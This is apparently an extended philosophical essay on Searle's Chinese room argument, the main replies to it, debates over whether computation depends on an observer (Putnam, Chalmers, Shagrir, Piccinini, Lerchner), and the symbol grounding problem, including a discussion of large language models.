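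This argument is not quite valid as it stands, because the second axiom is about human minds and leaves open whether some other kind of mind could exist without contents. We can fix this by reading the axiom as a claim about all minds. Then if running a certain program were enough for having a mind, it would also be enough for having contents. But if running a program provides only syntax, and syntax isn't enough for contents, then running a program can't be enough for having a mind.

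Few people reject the second axiom, although Dennett comes close to it with his view that brains only approximate an engine that runs on meanings. The first is more controversial. A program on a shelf is only text and, as Dennett pointed out, can't even add, but a running program is a physical process. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the step from program text to running program: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

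Searle had an answer to this in 1980. The same program can run on water pipes or, in an example of Joseph Weizenbaum's, on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Whatever the materials of a particular machine contribute is therefore not due to the program. This answer is better than the parody suggests, because a recipe specifies flour and butter, while a program doesn't specify any materials. But machines that run the same program have more in common than the shapes of some symbols. They also share a pattern of causes and effects, and computationalists think that the right pattern is enough for understanding. The first axiom can't rule that out just by calling the pattern syntax. (Searle later argued that syntax itself exists only relative to an observer.)

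Searle supported the third axiom with the room. It also fits the way logicians work, since they first lay down symbols and rules and then assign meanings separately. Georges Rey objected that symbols may have a meaning even if the rules for handling them never mention it. A bank's machine can sort banknotes by size alone, for example, and the notes are still worth money. A defender of Searle can answer that they are worth money only because people treat them that way, which is the interpretation claim again. The third axiom thus needs support from somewhere else, either from the room or from a theory of how symbols get their meaning. (Vincent Müller later tried to repair the argument by asking how a system that only computes could give its symbols meaning in the first place.)

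### Whether the whole room could understand

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though Searle, who is only one part of it, doesn't. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters.

Searle thought it absurd that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could combine with bits of paper to form a system that does. His main answer was to change the story so that the man memorizes the rules and the stored characters and does all the work in his head, outside the room. The man still doesn't know that any of the symbols refers to hamburgers. Since the whole system is now inside him, Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

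Neither version of the story establishes this. In the first, the man is part of the system, and a whole can do things its parts can't. No neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. In the second, the system is part of the man, and a part can do things the whole person can't. Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of the brain solve tensor equations to make the catch, but the catcher may not know how to solve one. So even if the man correctly reports that he understands no Chinese, something in him might understand it.

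David Cole has tried to identify that something. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people in restaurants, but a fluent speaker can also answer questions such as "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The Chinese answers to these would express beliefs, memories and wishes that Searle doesn't have, and his own would play no part in producing them. Cole infers that if running the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a person other than Searle. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

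Cole's conditional conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that any such person exists. Characters in novels also have beliefs and wishes that differ from their authors', but nobody thinks the characters understand anything.

Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply insist without argument that the system understands. That complaint is fair if they are trying to prove that it does, but Searle is the one offering a proof, so he needs to exclude the possibility that the system understands. He also argued that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough, we would have to say that stomachs understand, because we can describe digestion as information processing too. A computationalist can answer that digestion doesn't implement the right program. Searle responded that people could interpret food as information, but that relies on a further claim about interpretation,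 which the thought experiment was not designed to test.

### Robots, water pipes and other minds

Some critics agree that the room understands nothing, but think that a computer in a robot could understand. A child learns what a hamburger is by seeing and eating one. A robot with a television camera, arms and legs might connect its symbols with things in a similar way.

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more squiggles. As before, his ignorance doesn't settle what the robot understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if the robot smashed much of Tokyo, Searle wouldn't be guilty, because he is not the one doing it. Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle about programs alone, but objected that a little man in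 the head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that other links might work.

Searle's better point is that the robot reply is incompatible with computationalism, the view he was attacking, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the handling of symbols. If the robot understands "hamburger" partly because of its camera and its past encounters with hamburgers, then running the program was not sufficient. The reply may still leave hope of building a machine that understands.

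Another proposal is a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is following a story. In response, Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the Chinese answers come out. He thinks it obvious that neither the man, the pipes, nor the two together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

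In the original room Searle could consult his own mind, but here he relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked such intuitions in 1990 with the example of a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong, because he does make waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. The example shows that intuitions can mislead us about unfamiliar systems. But physicists had strong independent evidence for their theory of light, and nobody has comparable evidence that understanding is a pattern of computation.

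Gradual replacement is a more difficult case for Searle. When one of Otto's neurons fails, surgeons install an artificial one that does just what the old one did. Searle controls it by radio from his room, following a program. As Otto's disease gets worse, the surgeons replace more and more neurons, but he goes on talking exactly as before. If Otto ends up understanding nothing, there need not be an exact moment when he stopped understanding, just as there was no exact moment of change for Dennett's coin machine on its way to Panama. But Searle would have to accept that Otto could lose all understanding of his own words while neither he nor anyone else ever gave a sign of it.

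Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. But a computer that simulates an adding machine in full detail produces real sums. According to Chalmers, a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how its parts are organized. Rain needs water, so a simulated storm isn't a storm. Searle thinks understanding is like rain, computationalists think it is like addition, and the water-pipe example doesn't settle which view is right.

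The last of the standard objections, about other minds, is that we can tell that other people understand things only from their behavior, so if a computer behaves just as well, we should say that it understands too. Searle replied that his question was what he attributes to people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that a mental state can't be only computation and its output, because these can exist without it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that understanding is only behavior, but it doesn't help us decide when to believe that a machine understands. Searle granted that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person, but only until we learned that it was running a program.

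Critics also ask how understanding could have evolved if something without it could behave in all the same ways, since natural selection acts on what animals do. Searle could reply that brains may have evolved to produce clever behavior through understanding, even if other devices can produce it without understanding. Similarly, birds evolved wings, although airplanes show that there are other ways to fly.

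### Following rules for a reason

The man in the room does understand the English rules, and he knows what would count as applying them correctly. He must also have some reason to cooperate, such as the hope that the people outside will let him out. If he notices that he has handed back the wrong character, he has failed at something he was trying to do. None of this teaches him what a hamburger is, but the room would produce no answers if he didn't understand the rules and have a reason to follow them.

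The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made this the basis of her "English reply" to Searle, developed in her 1988 book. According to the passage reproduced in Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04*, she held that running a program always involves understanding, "at least of the rule-book", whether a person or a machine runs it.

This is easier to see for the man than for a machine. Boden's reason for thinking it true of a machine was that a program is more than syntax, since it makes the machine do things. The effects of its instructions give the program "a toehold in semantics". For example, an instruction to print a character makes the machine print one, and on this view that connection is a first, causal kind of meaning. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Boden's Reply* describes the result as a minimal kind of intentionality. *Weak Strong AI* goes further, defending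 the claim that a computer can understand some things solely by running a program, even if Chinese is not one of them.

Searle held the opposite view, that computers only act in accordance with rules and don't follow them in the sense that people do. A driver whose car engine is too weak to go faster than 50 km/h always acts in accordance with a 50 km/h speed limit, even without having heard of it. Another driver sees the sign and slows down. Only the second driver is following the rule, because the sign's meaning helps to explain why she slows down.

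A computer falls between these cases. The weak engine contains nothing that represents the speed limit, whereas a computer stores its instructions, and changing a stored instruction changes what the computer does. Rapaport draws a similar distinction between behaving in accordance with computational principles and executing them, and a computer that runs a program does execute it. But the second driver can also think about whether to obey the sign, and can recognize that she was speeding. If a faulty chip makes an ordinary computer skip a step, the computer just carries on. Engineers can add a part that detects such faults, but that part also only executes its instructions.

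This doesn't show that machines could never follow rules as people do. People's nerve cells don't consult any rules either, so a machine whose smallest steps are only causes and effects might still follow rules at a higher level.

Boden's reply therefore shows less than it seems to. If the connection between an instruction and its effect counts as understanding, then Searle was wrong to say that the computer understands exactly nothing. But this understanding is so minimal that a light switch comes close to having it, and it is not an understanding of hamburgers.

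Her point about the man is stronger, because it shows that he is a strange stand-in for a computer. Searle wanted to show what formal rules can do by themselves, yet he chose someone who already understands a language and has purposes of his own. Those purposes are the wrong ones for the comparison. The man wants to apply the rules correctly, while the Chinese answers may express a wish for breakfast. His own indifference to breakfast is no evidence that nothing in the room wants it. So the choice doesn't help Searle, even though it might seem that if this man doesn't learn Chinese from the program, a machine that begins with nothing should do no better.

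Searle thought we attribute understanding to machines because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". We say an automatic door knows when to open, but people wanted it to open and built it to do so. His explanation is plausible for doors and for Schank's program, SAM. Schank's group wanted SAM to answer questions about restaurants, and people read its output as answers, so it fits both the task claim and the interpretation claim. But Searle's conclusion was about every possible program, and the room doesn't show that all programs must be like SAM in this respect.

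### Meaning without an interpreter

Sloman (1985) argued in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* that even simple computers attach a primitive kind of meaning to some of their symbols. A stored address makes a computer read or change one particular place in its memory. Sloman held that, for the computer, the address refers to that place, whatever people take it to mean. A filing cabinet attaches no such meaning to the information it holds, because it does nothing with it.

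Reference to the outside world is harder. Sloman compares two programs that are almost the same, except that one has cameras and mechanical arms and the other has only a keyboard and screen. He thinks the second could still refer to the world, as a blind and paralyzed person who can talk and listen does. Some causal link to the world has to exist, but it can be indirect. Other people's reports connect the program with things it has never sensed, just as fossils connect paleontologists with animals they have never seen.

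Sloman also asks what could make a symbol mean "true" for the machine itself, a problem that purposes might solve. A circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 stands for "true". If 0 stands for "true", the same circuit computes "or", because it outputs 0 whenever at least one input is 0. One of his suggestions is that a machine might check its stored statements and reject those that fail. He thinks desires provide a deeper difference between true and false. True beliefs are the ones that generally help a thinker plan successfully for what it wants, although a true belief combined with a false one can still lead to disaster.

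This comes close to the acquisition claim. Sloman did think that the kind of understanding people have requires that information matters to them, but he didn't think this excludes machines. If a machine formed and revised its goals through years of experience, he argued, we could no longer say that it had only its programmer's desires, and it would use symbols for its own purposes. Without such goals, a machine might still understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant". Sloman saw no sharp line between real understanding and the rest, because people, animals and machines have different combinations of abilities and the word "understanding" is too imprecise to sort them all.

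Rapaport attacks Searle's third axiom with a theory he calls syntactic semantics. Syntax concerns relations among symbols, and semantics concerns relations between symbols and what they mean. But according to Rapaport, thinkers have direct access only to what is in their minds. When I see a hamburger, light reaches my eyes, and my brain combines two slightly different images into one. If my word "hamburger" and my idea of a hamburger are both in my head, the connection between them is internal, so he counts it as syntax, and a computer could have connections of the same kind. On this view, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese because he hasn't connected the characters with anything else he knows. Rapaport's own experience with the spreadsheet fits this, since he understood what he was doing once his assistant connected the steps with addition.

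This describes much of what happens when people come to understand something. However, even if we reach hamburgers only through inner ideas, it doesn't follow that the ideas' connections with one another make them about hamburgers. The base-10 and base-13 machines had the same inner connections but different standards of correctness. A very large network would have fewer possible readings, because more connections would have to fit, but it might still have more than one. Something outside the network, such as causes, history or use, would then have to determine which reading is correct. So Rapaport may have explained how a person grasps what an idea means, but not why it has that meaning.

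### How people judge the argument now

Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Julian Baggini, who wrote in 2009 that many people think functionalism never recovered from it, with Dennett, who in 2013 called it "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument". (Functionalism is the view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, and computationalism is one version of it.)

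Some of the disagreement comes from conflating different claims. *Searle's Chinese Box* (Hauser 1997) separates the claim that machines can think from the claim that thinking is computing. Searle accepted the first. He regarded brains as machines that think, and said that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt made a related distinction in 2002. They agreed that Searle had refuted the claim that any program that passes for a human speaker must understand, but argued that some actual programs do understand.

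Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, call Searle's argument fundamentally flawed because he never specifies where the rules come from. If they came from a complete simulation of a Chinese speaker, the man in the room would be just one part of that simulation, and we could conclude nothing about the simulated speaker from his ignorance. This is a reasonable objection, but it depends on a simulated person being equivalent to a real one, which Searle denied. Nunes and Antunes agree with him that appearing to understand a language isn't enough for understanding it. On their account, symbols get their meaning through experience of situations in which their use is relevant, and an agent's goals determine what is relevant.

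Large language models have made Searle's scenario less fanciful, because they answer questions on almost any subject using arithmetic that a person could in principle do by hand. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers may need about that many multiplications for each word, which would take a person more than 3,000 years at one per second. Dennett thought that such slowness matters, because something that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent. Tim Maudlin replied that being slow doesn't prevent a system from thinking. Maudlin seems right about understanding, since we wouldn't stop understanding English if we met creatures who thought a thousand times faster. But the slowness is another reason not to trust our intuitions about the man in the room.

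The writer Robert Wright has discussed the Chinese room with Yascha Mounk. Wright thinks language models perform core functions of the human mind. He compares their training to evolution because both keep the neural connections that work, although the changes in training are not random. A model receives what Wright calls "gibberish symbols", and nobody tells it what any word means. Yet once it predicts the symbols well, researchers find that its numbers represent the meanings of words.

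Wright's case challenges the third axiom because the model begins with only shapes and ends up with an inner organization that reflects what words mean. Searle could reply that the numbers represent meanings only for the researchers who study them, and that a man who did all the multiplications by hand would still learn no Chinese. As before, the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the whole system understands. The first point is harder to dismiss, because people meant something by the training text they wrote, and the meaning of the model's patterns might come from them. But if Millikan is right that a history of selection can give an inner state its meaning, training might provide such a history, and the model's states could then stand for things even if no researcher ever looked at them.

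## Whether computing depends on an observer, from 1988

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that computers handle symbols and asked whether that is enough for understanding. By 1990 he thought he had conceded too much, and argued that nothing in a machine's physics makes its voltages symbols.

### One gate, two functions

Computers consist largely of gates, which are small circuits that take in voltages and output a single voltage. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) describe a gate that is either an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on how one reads it. They take the example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues.

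| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The same gate computes AND if 5 volts means 1 and OR if 0 volts means 1. Sloman used a similar circuit to ask which signal means "true", but here even which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0 depends on interpretation.

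Swapping the labels doesn't always change the function. The standard circuit for adding three binary digits has two output wires, one for the twos and one for the ones. If one input is high and two are low, the twos wire is low and the ones wire is high. If high means 1, the circuit has computed 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If high means 0, it has computed 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The circuit adds correctly on both readings, whatever the inputs. Bishop and Nasuto accept that larger systems generally allow fewer consistent readings, but they hold that what a system computes always depends partly on the reading.

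### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam did more than almost anyone to popularize the idea that mental states are computational states. In *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued against it, by claiming to prove that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof. Applied to a rock, it goes like this:

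1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from outside always affect it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B.
4. Let "A" stand for any physical state the rock is in during stages 1, 3, 5 and 7, and "B" for any it is in during stages 2, 4 and 6.
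5. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

Grouping the rock's stages differently makes it match any other automaton. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one. Putnam accepted that a rock can't match an automaton that has inputs and outputs. But he argued that anything that produces the right outputs for its inputs would match every automaton with the same inputs and outputs, so its inner workings would make no difference.

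Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), reached a similar result in less detail. He wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program. But he thought a stricter definition of computing could probably rule this out, and his main argument doesn't depend on the wall example. That argument compares computers with carburetors, which can be made of brass or steel but must all produce a certain physical effect. A computer only needs something we can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle concluded that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass, and that a process is a computation only relative to someone who treats it as one.

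Searle compared computers with chairs. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they wouldn't function as chairs unless someone used them that way. Similarly, we might find a pattern of events in a brain that matches a program, but he thought that wouldn't make the brain a computer.

One common reply is that a computer doesn't need an inner reader, because its work breaks down into steps too simple to require any intelligence. To multiply six by eight, it adds six to itself seven times. To add, it converts the numbers to binary and follows a simple routine made up only of steps like printing a zero or erasing a one. Searle answered that even at the lowest level, somebody has to count a voltage as a zero. Otherwise we could say that a nail computes how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood.

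Searle is convincing that being a chair depends on an observer. But he also says that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone describes them as pumps, and he gives no independent reason to think that computing is more like being a chair than like pumping. A computationalist can reply that what matters is the pattern of causes and effects, which Searle agrees we could find in nature. However, such patterns may not be rare enough to be interesting, since Putnam seemed to find all of them in a rock.

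### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers replies that Putnam matched only one run of the automaton. If both inputs of the gate stay at 0 volts for an hour, the output does too, and a dead wire at 0 volts would match that record. But unlike the wire, the gate would have put out 5 volts if both inputs had been at 5 volts. According to Chalmers, a system implements an automaton only if it would make every transition in the automaton's table, including those that never come up.

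The rock fails this test in two ways. A slight change in its surroundings could have sent it into a different state, so its changes from A to B are not reliable. And if the automaton has states that it didn't enter during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

Chalmers then showed that Putnam's proof is easy to repair. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for one sequence of the automaton's states. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a sequence that begins with a state the first one left out, and so on. Such an object implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because from any starting state they can only follow a fixed sequence.

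Inputs make the requirement harder to meet, but still too easy. Suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, and another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it implements the second machine's automaton, although it never tests whether a number is prime. Chalmers solved this by using automata whose states have separate parts, like the squares on Turing's strip of paper. A physical system must then have a separate part for each, and these parts must affect one another in the right ways. Rocks and nearly all other objects fail to meet this condition for a complicated program.

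Some critics doubt that transitions that never happen can matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop defended a weaker version of Putnam's result that covers only a single run over a limited time. Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking an unused connection could change what a system experiences. This is a serious problem for theories of experience. It is less serious for theories of understanding, because someone who would answer "no" to any question about a story hasn't understood it, even if "no" is the correct answer to the one question they were asked.

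#### A gate with three levels

Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock, but they don't give every device a single computation. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes a gate that has three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. This table uses 1, 4 and 8 volts as examples of the three ranges:

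| Inputs | Output | If 1 means over 5 V | If 1 means over 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V, 1 V | 1 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 1 V, 4 V | 4 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 1 V, 8 V | 4 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 4 V, 4 V | 4 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 4 V, 8 V | 4 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 8 V, 8 V | 8 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The gate computes AND with the higher cutoff and OR with the lower one. Higher voltages count as 1 under both readings, and both fit every possible transition. Shagrir argues that engineers could use such gates to build large machines that run two different complicated programs at once. If running a certain program were enough to have a mind, such a machine might have two minds.

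Shagrir calls it ad hoc to insist that only the most detailed description counts, which here is the one with three levels. That rule would imply that people could cease to have minds if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

The choice of cutoff matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the gate wears out and gives 6 volts when its inputs are 1 and 8. Read as an AND gate, it has made a mistake, because it gave 1 when it should have given 0, but read as an OR gate, it is still right. Chalmers's reply leaves only a few possible readings, but when those conflict, the gate's physical behavior doesn't determine whether it has made a mistake. Shagrir points out that computer scientists can choose a cutoff by considering what people want the machine to do. A theory that explains minds by computation can't do this, because it would be using the purposes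 of minds to explain minds.

### What the device is for

The philosophers Marcin Miłkowski, in *Explaining the Computational Mind* (2013), and Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Physical Computation* (2015), try to avoid this circle. On their mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to change some of its states according to a rule. The rule concerns differences between the states, not what they are made of, so the states could be voltages or water levels. They don't have to represent anything.

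Suppose Shagrir's gate controls a factory press with two buttons, set far enough apart to keep both of the worker's hands out of danger. A pressed button sends 8 volts, and an unpressed one sends 1 volt. The press should come down only if the worker presses both, so the gate's job is to compute AND. In a house with one doorbell button at the front and another at the back, the same gate could have the job of computing OR, because the bell should ring when a visitor presses either button.

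Piccinini suggested in 2008 that we look at how a device or animal interacts with its surroundings, for example through a keyboard and display or through senses and muscles. Shagrir objects that this can leave the same ambiguity. An arm might move slowly at a middle voltage and fast at a high one, so we would still have to decide whether slow movement counts as moving. He is right that the physical connections alone don't settle this, but the device's function can. A press that comes down on a worker's hand is faulty even if it comes down slowly, so for the press, slow movement counts as moving.

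On the mechanistic account, by contrast, the first gate has one computation with two names, because its two readings group the voltages in the same way and only swap the names "0" and "1". If that gate controlled the press, "the press moves only if both buttons are down" and "the press stays still if either button is up" would state the same fact. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), Piccinini accepts that the names are arbitrary but thinks that the way a mechanism processes its states determines which of them belong together. A drawback of this view is that nothing in the mechanism makes the gate's computation AND rather than OR.

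On this account, computing does depend on purposes, at least in the sense in which hearts have them, but the purposes need not belong to a mind. Piccinini counts a stable contribution to an organism's goals as a function, and these goals include survival as well as what people consciously want. Miłkowski relies on natural selection. If either is right, a brain could compute although nobody built it or interprets it, and the interpretation claim would be false as it stands. The press still depends on people, because its function comes from what factory owners and workers want.

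It is less clear that this helps computationalism. If two physically identical gates compute different things because one is in a press and the other in a doorbell, the right inner steps are not enough for the right computation. Swampman raises the same problem, because on a historical theory of function his brain has no functions and so computes nothing. Shagrir notes that Piccinini can accept this because he isn't trying to show that computation is sufficient for a mind. But a computationalist would have to say that a mind depends on a program together with its history or surroundings, which concedes much of what the critics wanted.

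Bishop and Nasuto argue that the account doesn't get rid of the observer. Natural selection favors mechanisms that do something useful, they say, but it doesn't give them a unique computational description. Suppose an animal has a cell that works like Shagrir's gate, and the animal freezes if one eye sees a shadow and runs if both do. Selection could have favored both responses, so AND and OR would each describe part of what the cell is for. Function therefore doesn't always determine a single description, as with the frog whose prey was both an insect and food. But both descriptions would be true of the cell before a biologist chose between them, so the example doesn't show that its having a computational function depends on that choice.

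### Whether an algorithm includes its goal

The same dispute arises for algorithms before anyone builds a machine to run them. Hill includes a purpose in the definition of an algorithm, while Rapaport thinks the steps are enough. Each is partly right, because an algorithm's "goal" can mean either its specification or someone's reason for using it. For example, Euclid's method is specified to output the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and someone might use it to simplify a fraction.

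A program can only have a bug relative to a specification. If a programmer writes "subtract" instead of "add", the steps are a faulty way of adding but a correct way of subtracting. This supports Hill, but Rapaport can treat the specification as separate and call only the steps the algorithm. Either way, the specification doesn't come from the steps. People's reasons for wanting the output don't affect whether the program is correct, since a program that computes common divisors is just as correct if nobody has any use for them. Hill's definition therefore supports the interpretation claim, which is about specifications, more directly than the task claim, which is about reasons.

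Some specifications also depend on the outside world. The philosopher Carol Cleland gives the example of a recipe for hollandaise sauce. Whether its steps produce the sauce depends on how eggs and butter behave, which studying the instructions as symbols would not reveal.

In *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind* (2006), John-Michael Kuczynski distinguishes an expression's physical shape from its syntactic form, and argues that the computational theory fails whichever of these "formal" refers to. "Nobody is in the room" differs from "Socrates is in the room" by only one word, but the second sentence implies that someone is in the room and the first implies that no one is. A machine that responds only to shapes needs a special rule for "nobody", and a person has to know what the word means to write that rule.

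This is a good warning against assuming that shape and logical form always match. But logicians have deliberately designed notations in which they do, which is why a program like Lean can check a proof by shape alone. People don't always have to write the rule, since a language model learns from examples to treat "nobody" differently from "Socrates", but people did write those examples and knew what the examples meant.

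### Lerchner's mapmaker

The best-known recent version of the observer argument is by Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no computation could produce consciousness, because computation requires a conscious being to begin with. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he was not speaking for his employer. Although his conclusion is about consciousness, most of the argument concerns how physical states come to be symbols:

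1. Voltages and other physical quantities vary continuously.
2. Some systems settle into stable states, as a transistor does at 5 volts. Physics alone explains this, and Lerchner calls it discretization.
3. To compute, a system needs a finite set of symbols, and someone must assign the stable states to them. He calls this alphabetization.
4. Only a being with concepts can do this, and it gets its concepts by finding what its experiences have in common. Lerchner calls such a being a mapmaker.
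5. So experience comes before computation and can't be a product of it.

Lerchner argues against Piccinini by describing a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One person could read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backward, and a third as stock prices. Lerchner concludes that the mechanism produces the physical states, but an interpreter has to decide which symbols they represent.

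The example shows that the voltages don't determine what they represent. But on Piccinini's view a computation need not represent anything, so the voltages could still determine one. The example also describes a single series of states, as Putnam's rock example does, so it omits what the device would have done with different voltages.

Step 3 has a similar problem. Lerchner says that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that the mapmaker has decided to ignore. But in an ordinary digital circuit, the change doesn't affect the next gate's output, because gates turn slightly weak or strong signals back into standard ones. The circuit itself therefore treats a range of voltages as the same. Engineers designed it to do this, but it does so whether or not anyone is observing it.

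Living cells also group different things without having concepts. When a cell builds a protein, it reads its genes three letters at a time, and six of the 64 possible triplets make it add the same building block, leucine. Lerchner could call the cell a mapmaker, since he describes the mapmaker as a whole organism that divides up its surroundings through its metabolism. But then he would have to attribute experience to bacteria or accept that something without experience can have an alphabet.

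He also argues that the meaning of a symbol never makes anything happen in a computer. A gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch the same way if the voltage stood for nothing. That is true, but a nerve cell also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that an organism's concepts are physical states, made out of its experience, and therefore have physical effects. This is a substantial theory of concepts, and the facts about gates don't establish it.

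He concedes more about meaning than his title suggests. He agrees that sensors and motors can connect a robot's symbols with things in the world, and denies only that this connection gives the robot experience. Someone could accept both points and still think the robot's symbols are about something.

### Labels and causes

Ma and Kanai reply that Lerchner treats two different choices as one. We can call a high voltage "1", "0" or "Beethoven", and none of these labels can be wrong, because changing them doesn't change any prediction about the circuit. But if we claim that the circuit responds differently above and below 1 volt, we can test this by changing the voltage, and may find that we are wrong. Ma and Kanai accept that scientists must choose which variables to study and where a system begins and ends, but they think the system's own behavior then determines the right level of detail.

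Shagrir's gate is a good test of this, because its AND and OR descriptions both fit the results of any experiment. One measure that Ma and Kanai mention is Erik Hoel's effective information. For a gate, it measures how much the inputs reveal about the output if every combination of inputs is equally likely. AND and OR each score about 0.81 bits. The three-level description scores about 0.99, so it is the best of the three by this measure, whatever anyone prefers. But the score doesn't explain why the press shouldn't come down when a worker has pressed only one button. Ma and Kanai have a plausible answer to the objection that computations exist only for observers, but it doesn't explain what computations are for. They leave open whether purposes help to determine what a system computes.

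Another critic, in *Computation Enables Action*, admires some of Lerchner's concepts but finds it absurd to call machine consciousness impossible, since biological brains are not magical. This objection does not apply to Lerchner's position, because he allows that an artificial system with the right physical makeup could be conscious and denies only that a program could make it conscious.

Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner but argue that most of his ideas are old. They trace the distinction between a map and its territory to Alfred Korzybski in 1933, and the difference between simulating something and producing it to Searle. Luciano Floridi had described studying one system at several levels of abstraction, though he meant this as a method, not a theory of what exists. They also cite Winograd and Flores, who thought computations get their meaning from human practices.

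Bishop and Nasuto reply to Kanai that "the right causal organization" describes a type of system, and types are abstract. Each machine's causes and effects are real, but somebody has to decide which machines count as having the same organization. The same argument would make storms, hearts and metabolism depend on an observer, since these are also types whose boundaries people draw. Yet storms happen whether or not anyone classifies them. Bishop and Nasuto think that consciousness depends on metabolism, by which living things maintain themselves. They say that each conscious episode is identical to a particular physical process, whatever type we assign it to. A defender of computation could say the same about each run of a program.

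Bishop and Nasuto also discuss an argument by Ron Chrisley that is harder to dismiss. Driving a McLaren isn't sufficient to win a Grand Prix, which also takes skill, a good strategy and a pit crew, but the car can be an essential part of one winning combination. Computation might likewise be an essential part of what makes some system conscious, even if it isn't sufficient. They answer that the physical car wins the race, not the description "McLaren", and that a computation is likewise only a description of the physical processes that cause everything the system does. That answer succeeds only if they have already shown that computations are only descriptions. If the way a circuit groups its voltages is a real feature of the circuit, then its computation can be a real part of the combination, as the car is.

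## How symbols get meaning and whether that takes desire, from 1990

Even if a circuit's computation is a real feature of the circuit, its symbols may mean nothing to the machine. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could come to mean something to the machine, and not only to the people who read them.

### Learning from a dictionary alone

Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese with nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more unknown words. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they already know a language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and that a machine that only handles symbols is in the same position.

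A made-up dictionary with three entries shows the difficulty:

- A *dax* is a *blick* with a *fep*.
- A *blick* is a *dax* without a *fep*.
- A *fep* is what a *dax* has and a *blick* lacks.

We could memorize these entries and correctly answer that a blick has no fep. But the words might mean zebra, horse and striped coat, or they might mean moped, bicycle and motor. A full dictionary would rule out most such readings, but it still wouldn't connect any word with a horse. A few connections from outside the dictionary would help us understand other entries. If we learned that *blick* means horse and *fep* means striped coat, for example, we could work out what *dax* means.

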